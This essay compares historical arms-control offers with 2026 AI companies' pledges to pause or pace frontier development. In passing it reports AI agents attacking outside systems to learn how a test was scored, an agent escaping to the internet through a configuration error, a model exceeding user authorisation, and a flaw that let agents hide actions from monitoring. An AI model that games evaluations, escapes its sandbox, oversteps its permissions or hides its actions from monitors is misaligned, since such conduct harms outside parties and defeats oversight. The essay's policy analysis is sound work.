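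Hughes had also wanted to cap smaller ships. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan three fifths of those amounts. France refused tight limits on submarines, and Britain would not limit the ships it needed to hunt them. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could have.

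Navies promptly began building cruisers of exactly that size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them, because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The United States, Britain and Japan closed the gap after eight years, agreeing in London in 1930 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also extended the holiday in battleship building to the end of 1936.

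Most of the cheating concerned size. Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and foreign observers could not easily detect the excess from the shore. Nobody secretly built a battleship while the treaty was in force. The treaty permitted each large navy to turn two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which Hughes had named for scrapping, and they took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

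Japanese politics turned against the naval limits before Japan abandoned them. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted the London limits over the objections of the naval staff, and a nationalist shot him in November 1930. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It was free to exceed the limits from the end of 1936, and in November 1937 it began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons. Japan had stopped reporting the size of its ships and the builders hid the *Yamato* behind screens, so foreign navies greatly underestimated how big it was.

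Restraint on capital ships had lasted almost fifteen years. Japan announced its departure in advance, so it did not surprise the United States. The Americans were weaker at sea than they could have been, partly because they had not built all the smaller ships the treaties allowed. Congress began to correct this in 1934.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 it had some agents meant to kill and others meant to make soldiers ill for a week or two. Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents) that no one had reviewed the policy for over 15 years. He said publicly that he was giving up the weapons because their effects could be massive, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

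In private, officials mostly discussed whether the weapons were useful. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, summed up the doubts at a preparatory meeting on 30 October, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The United States would need time to detect a biological attack and retaliate, and its biological weapons would then take time to work. It also had nuclear weapons, so it didn't need to retaliate with biological ones. Kissinger's staff had written, in the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that using biological weapons for deterrence or retaliation was "doubtful at best".

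The full National Security Council met on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a collection of documents, includes the minutes. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, said that the disease might take two weeks to appear and the reply two weeks more, and that nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, said that biological weapons did not deter anyone. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the stocks and the option to make more. But he measured those stocks in pounds, said that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and admitted that the chiefs cared more about chemical weapons.

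Some experts think the weapons worked better than this suggests. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. Officials at the October meeting also agreed that the weapons could be highly effective against civilians, and that a country could acquire them before nuclear ones. This suggests a different reason for giving them up, which is that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poor countries more than it helped the United States, which already had an expensive one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, gave him studies of the weapons' high risks and limited use.

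The president also stood to gain politically. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of American chemical and biological programmes, as Wampler (2001) describes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. DuBridge urged the White House to publicise a renunciation widely, and Nixon announced it in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) as one of several "major initiatives in the disarmament field".

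In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), Nixon limited the biological programme to defensive research, such as work on vaccines, and told the Pentagon to plan how to dispose of the stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He kept chemical weapons, which his generals valued more, and still allowed tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Officials who wanted to keep lethal chemicals had argued that giving them up unilaterally would throw away a bargaining chip. The argument did not save the biological weapons, because almost nobody except the Joint Chiefs thought them worth keeping.

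### A convention without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban them only together with chemical weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, Nixon's decision gave the talks momentum, and Moscow dropped its objection in March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

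Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of kinds or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, and to destroy any such stocks they have. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. Baruch had refused to accept such a veto for atomic energy in 1946.

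American officials had known about the problem from the beginning. At the October meeting, Admiral Frank Vannoy of the Joint Chiefs said that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country was producing the weapons. Kissinger added that officials would learn little even from seeing a plant, because the same equipment could be used for offence, defence or ordinary medicine. Only intrusive inspections could settle the matter, and one official expected those to cause complications for the United States too.

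Another official, William Cargo, pointed out that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, because it would then have nothing more to lose by signing and might bind others. Kissinger agreed to present this as an argument for the British draft. The argument was sound but incomplete. It gave the Americans little reason to insist on inspections, and it did not address what a treaty that nobody could check would be worth if another member went on arming.

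The exception for defensive research also made suspicion hard to remove. Nixon's order let scientists study offensive uses of germs when they needed to know what to defend against. Vannoy thought defenders would need actual weapons to test their defences. A foreign government that learned of such work could not easily tell whether it was defensive. In 2001 the United States refused to sign a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention, partly to protect its defensive research and its companies' secrets.

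### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and at about the same time greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which introduces a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the programme as by far the largest that any country has had.

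Much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organisation the government founded in 1973. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports some forty research and production sites, including a dozen large complexes. About half of the staff developed new weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. Vannoy had doubted in 1969 that commercial plants could produce biological weapons, although he conceded that a country might adapt such plants in wartime. Biopreparat's civilian work was real, which made it a much more convincing cover for the military work.

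In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and got the same answer, which some Western scientists, including Meselson, found plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, which found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that lay downwind of the plant on a single day.

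Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for well over a decade. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in early 1992 that the programme had existed, and on 11 April he ordered an end to offensive research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, concluded that officials did not obey him. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to suspect sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreigners never saw the main military laboratories.

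### When each kind of offer makes sense

The 1921 offer cost far more than the 1969 one. The $330 million that Hughes was ready to write off was more than 6% of a year's federal spending. The $7 million a year that Wheeler mentioned was less than 0.01% of the defence budget.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let v be what a weapon is worth to its owner after the cost of keeping it, and b what the owner gains if its rival gives up the same weapon. Going first without conditions may change the rival's chance of giving it up from p to p′. It pays if

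(p′ − p)b > v

A conditional offer is worthwhile if b, the gain from the rival disarming, is larger than v, the net value of keeping one's own weapon, because the owner gives up its weapon only if the rival does too. Suppose b is 10. If v is 6, as it might be for a battleship fleet, going first is worthwhile only if it makes the rival more than 60 percentage points likelier to follow, while a conditional offer is worthwhile without any such effect. If v is 0.5, going first is worthwhile if it raises that likelihood by just over 5 points. If the weapon costs more than it is worth, so that v is below zero, its owner gains by giving it up even when the rival's plans do not change.

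A conditional offer works only if the owner can see whether the rival has complied. Hughes could, because scrapping a battleship was as public as building one. If Nixon had tried to trade American biological weapons for Soviet ones, he might have given them up in return for a promise that Moscow was breaking. So a state should prefer a conditional offer for a valuable weapon that is easy to count, and can give up a weapon it does not need without waiting for its rival. The hardest case is a weapon that is both valuable and easy to hide. Washington regards frontier AI as very valuable, so Hughes's offer is a closer precedent than Nixon's, as long as each side can check what the other is building.

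### Did going first invite the cheating?

Vannoy warned in 1969 that if a treaty sharply limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with none of its own. Critics of unilateral restraint can argue that something like this happened. Nixon gave up the American weapons before talks on a convention had produced results, so he had nothing left to trade for inspections. Moscow could sign a treaty without inspections, secretly keep its programme, and become the only great power with biological weapons. In terms of the formula, the American renunciation made Soviet restraint less likely, because a weapon is worth more to a state whose rival has none.

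The timing fits this argument but does not prove the cause. The Soviet programme was decades old, and its scientists were also eager to exploit new discoveries in genetics. Nixon probably could not have traded his stocks for inspections, because Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors on their territory since 1946. The evidence about Soviet motives is also thin. The National Defense University points out that most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, and that even its managers lacked clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions.

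The other reading is that the United States gained by giving up a weapon it did not need. It saved a little money and ended dangerous work at home. More important, it helped produce a convention that most countries have joined, and no government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons. If the United States had kept perfecting them, other countries would have found it easier to justify doing the same. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States, which still had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter it.

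On the evidence, Soviet cheating did not leave the United States much worse off than it would have been had it kept its own biological weapons. American anthrax could not have protected American cities from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines and early warning might have, and Nixon's order allowed both. Nuclear deterrence works poorly against an attacker who can hide, and officials in 1969 thought that a secret attack was the best use of biological weapons, but a few pounds of American agents would not have solved that problem either. The greater loss was that American officials did not know what the Soviet Union was making. If they had, they might have spent more on defence. The Soviet programme also left Russia with dangerous materials and trained specialists after 1991, which worried other countries for years.

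Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had disarmed. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that American intelligence officers spread false stories of a secret programme that continued after 1969, and that this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The CIA also violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate investigation revealed the stock in 1975. Real Soviet suspicion is hard to separate from propaganda, because the Soviet Union had been falsely accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949, according to Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

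If the suspicion was real, the Soviet Union was cheating partly because it thought its rival was cheating too. Nixon's announcement could not prevent this, because he had offered no way to check that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed for years that the Americans had a secret programme. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that visited the old American sites, including the plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and came away convinced that the Americans had stopped long before.

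## AI companies that call for a slowdown and keep building

Hughes opened the Washington Conference by listing American ships he was ready to scrap, but the first widely known call to slow frontier AI came mostly from people who had no frontier AI projects of their own to give up.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If the companies did not agree to a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua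 Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No major laboratory paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but was still extending GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Amodei declined to sign the letter, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, an investment newsletter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so nobody could have used the time well. But the signatories had also wanted to use the six months to write shared safety rules and set up independent audits, which Amodei now asks for.

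Elon Musk also signed the letter. He had incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date. The press found out in April, Musk announced the company in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. The pause would have applied to xAI too, but such a new company could hardly have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 within six months anyway. It would have hired staff and bought chips while its rivals waited. Like the freeze on guns in 1899, the pause would have affected the parties unequally even though its terms were the same for all of them.

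### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, and set the security and safeguards that each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were, regardless of what its rivals did.

Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company gave four reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had not passed the laws it had hoped would bind its rivals. The policy's highest safety levels required more security than it thought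 one company could achieve alone. If careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks instead.

The last reason was as valid in 2023 as in 2026. But the promise required little of Anthropic while the models that could trigger a pause were years away, and Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it could have required a significant sacrifice.

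### Offers to stop if the others do

Several laboratory heads have since said that they would, or might, stop if everyone else did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company did not think this had happened yet, but it wanted the world to have a way to slow down or briefly stop AI development before it did. Ojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* stresses that this option was to be verifiable and to cover laboratories in several countries. According to Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Anthropic reasoned that a company that paused alone, with no way to check on the others, might let the least cautious developer take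 the lead.

The engineering blog Tech Trenches dismissed the offer at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse. Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 offer to forgo the bomb had the same weakness. Hughes would also have kept his ships if Japan had refused, but nobody called his offer empty. He had named the ships, the tonnage and the years, so the other governments could accept. No laboratory head has yet said which rivals would have to join, how long the stop would last, or who would inspect it.

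### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies wrote a joint letter to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the first signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

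The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools needed to slow automated AI research, in case the technology advances faster than its developers can manage. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, breaks the case into three claims: that the companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow it down is a good remedy. Fist and Khan are uncertain about these claims but favour preparing now, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

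On the day the letter came out, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", though his own chief scientist had just signed the letter.

### Amodei's first essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident of July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how their test was scored. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

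He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

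Anthropic took only the first step on its own. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

The second step needs the government's help partly because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust rules, whatever their motives.

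According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's third step came with the condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese developers, protect American models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So he asked American companies to slow themselves and governments to slow the Chinese ones. A Chinese laboratory that agreed to everything in his plan would still not get the chips. That may be sound policy if he is right about dictatorships, but it offers Beijing much less than the 60% of American tonnage that Hughes offered Tokyo.

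Other American companies responded quickly. Altman promised evaluators the same access, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without promising anything, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord, which the Associated Press described as one to "self-police", is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures may make the companies more careful, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI.

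Anthropic's example therefore had some effect on its rivals. It was also the least demanding of the three steps. Inviting inspectors is a much better first move than stopping a training run, according to the rule that explained Nixon's decision.

### The second essay and its five principles

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It turns from what companies should do to what Congress should require. The table compares what Anthropic already does with his five principles, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and other press reports describe them.

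| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or by firms it licenses, with power to block unsafe models | Tests its models before release, as its main rivals do |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
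| Speed limits on self-improvement | Possibly 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release past set thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next frontier Claude model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January. He called six weeks a very substantial concession in a race where American companies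 are rarely more than a few months apart.

On China he supported three bills in Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

### How a speed limit would work

The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. Suppose a company takes T days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and must wait w days before using a new model to help build the next. If the company makes no progress during the wait, it can build 365/(T + w) models a year.

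| Days to build the next model | Models a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

When a model takes 120 days to build, Anthropic's own 14-day wait cuts the pace by about a tenth. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would cut the pace by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine tenths. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly now but would slow runaway development sharply, which is what its supporters want.

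The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. The rule also leaves a company some room to cheat. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment research from its 14 days and decides for itself which research qualifies. Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful as a researcher. A company could also avoid the wait by claiming that a new model does not advance the frontier. A law would need someone inside the company to check such claims, so the speed limit would depend on the embedded evaluators.

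Anthropic wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one it imposes on itself, as one would expect of a company that will accept a heavy burden only if its rivals do the same.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. They want the shared limits to loosen as safety methods improve.

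To measure capability they favour perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, so a lower number is better. In general, for N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

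Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to compute, and rivals could compare results if they all used the same text and divided it up the same way. But reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers toward that kind of training, as limits on calibre would have pushed gunmakers toward higher rates of fire.

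OpenAI has started to publish its own scores, which it considers commercially sensitive. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it also complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two men did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

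### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI was the first to pause training. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, as it announced on 18 August, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported at the end of September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because in tests it did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

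Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks in August | Running again |
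| OpenAI | All training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Running again, with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Shelved, with another flagship released in November |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Two new models released on 9 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Still on hold until January |

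Most of these pauses were made to fix problems. A company that cared only about profit would also stop training agents that kept attacking strangers, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would slow down for everyone's sake, though it did give something up by pausing. During the second pause, it had its own agents look for ways out, and they found several that it had not known about.

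The delay in pretraining is different because Amodei undertook it without an accident to prompt him. Tech Trenches doubts that it means much, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date in November or will see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company changed its schedule in some way.

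It is harder to know what Anthropic does with the chips in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks improving those models. It could then postpone the next round while giving up almost nothing. The transfer of 100 staff makes that less likely, but only someone who sees how the company uses its chips could rule it out.

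The delay is also small compared with how fast the models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that rate, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress on those tasks as about 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

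### "They could just stop"

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the July letter by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The companies reply that if they stopped, less careful people would continue the work.

To illustrate this reply, a reader of StanislavKrym's post assumed, roughly in line with Amodei's own estimate of the danger, that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company reaches superintelligence first and a 60% chance if any other company does. Under those assumptions, a careful company that stops alone seems to make a good outcome less likely.

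The calculation leaves out the effect of the careful company on everyone else's speed. Let f be its chance of getting there first, and let c be the amount by which one more strong competitor lowers the chance of a good outcome for all of them, because they hurry. If the careful company stays in the race, the chance of a good outcome is

f(0.8 − c) + (1 − f)(0.6 − c) = 0.6 + 0.2f − c

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 if a careful company leaves the race. If it stays, its care raises that chance by 0.2f, where f is its chance of winning, but its presence makes the others hurry, which lowers the chance by c. The company should stay only if 0.2f is larger than c. If it has a one in four chance of winning, its care adds 5 percentage points, and staying does harm if making the others hurry takes away more than 5. Nobody knows how large c is, but Amodei grants in his second essay that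 being ahead speeds up the whole field, so he can't think c is zero.

Every company that uses this reply has to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but they cannot all be right. OpenAI says it cannot tell what standards its rivals follow, and OpenAI had the worst accident of 2026. Anthropic considers itself more careful, but Amodei admits that it had similar, less severe incidents.

The pauses support the reply only in part. OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and remained one of the leading developers. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic still completed the largest share sale on record in November, raising $81 billion. So a leading company can stop for weeks, or delay a release for months, without losing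 its place. Holding back a release is easier than stopping work, though, because the company can keep using the model in its own research. The reply is mainly about stopping research for as long as half a year, which none of these companies has done.

### Protecting a market position

When big companies ask for safety rules, critics suspect that they want to keep small ones out. The Next Web calls this an accusation, not a proven motive. Sacks based his objection on compliance costs, but a slowdown would help the leading companies more directly. Competitors who agree to slow down together keep their relative positions and spend less on chips. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Members of a cartel want much the same thing, which is a good reason to let a government set the terms.

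Critics also have a financial reason for doubt. Quartz complained about an earlier essay that Amodei wanted to both sell the engine and mind the speed limit. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October someone leaked Anthropic's draft of a bill that would have overridden many state laws on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think the bill was clearly better than no bill. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection from competitors and lawsuits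 would not ask for such a law.

The companies' usual defence explains why they want a law, but not why any particular law should be easy for them to comply with, and the details of the law will matter more than the motive. Rules that begin at a high level of capability, as they would under Amodei's fifth principle, don't apply to a start-up until it has a frontier model, and by then audits cost little compared with its chips.

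### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, approves of most of what Amodei asks for but thinks it is far from enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, goes further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligence.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is about Anthropic's theory of how it does good, which Amodei calls a race to the top. In this theory, Anthropic shows that a safe practice is possible, recruits and customers reward it, and other companies copy it to keep up. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead but still works to some extent when it is behind. Mowshowitz thinks that concession removes much of the reason to lead. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even the best practice in the industry is badly inadequate.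 The companies' usual reply, that slowing down would hand the lead to someone worse, does not fully answer this, since a company could set an example from second place while one of the present leaders stayed ahead.

Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts, without showing, that careful work can make the risk very small. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time. It is hard for Anthropic to break a promise that depends on its own judgement. The 2023 promise, which at least had written triggers, lasted less than two and a half years.

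The writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone who matters joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because of the danger of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe. Only the first reason disappears if China joins. If the other two are enough by themselves, Anthropic would keep building even if its rivals stopped, and the claim that it can't stop alone is irrelevant. If they are not enough, Amodei could offer to pause if the others do, but he has not made that offer.

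Mowshowitz doubts that the reports and audits in the laws would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps a separate one that it takes seriously. Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far, but he reports that the laboratories, anxious about their trade secrets, have not given them all the access an employee would have. The evaluators' findings already justify the idea. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had patched every such flaw in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

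## What would happen if the United States slowed down alone

Opponents of an American slowdown usually assume that Chinese developers would continue at full speed and take the lead. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead. On that assumption, if American developers had a seven-month lead and halved their pace, they would lose half a month of it every month, and Chinese developers would catch up after 14 months.

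That calculation is right only if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how dependent it is, which concluded that the United States could slow down for a while, even without an agreement with China, and probably stay ahead.

### The estimate step by step

ChinaTalk's analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch measures the gap by public release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure that is the author's own guess.

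The next step is to work out how far behind Chinese developers would be without American help. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

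lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The actual gap is about half as long. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the gap by about 6.5 months. In the formula, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk adds the 6.5 months to Epoch's seven and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow.

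That total leaves out the two extra months, which would bring it to more than 15 months. Alternatively, the figure of 13 is right, and Chinese laboratories are really nine months behind but make up only four. The second possibility is worse for the argument, because an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers less if they depend less on American models.

### How firm the seven months are

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. For each day since 2023, it measured China's lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

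The result is sensitive to small differences in the scores. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was more than eight months. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was only 1.5 points behind o3, and its true score could plausibly have been several points higher or lower. If Epoch had treated scores within two points as equal, the gap in its data would have been nearly six months.

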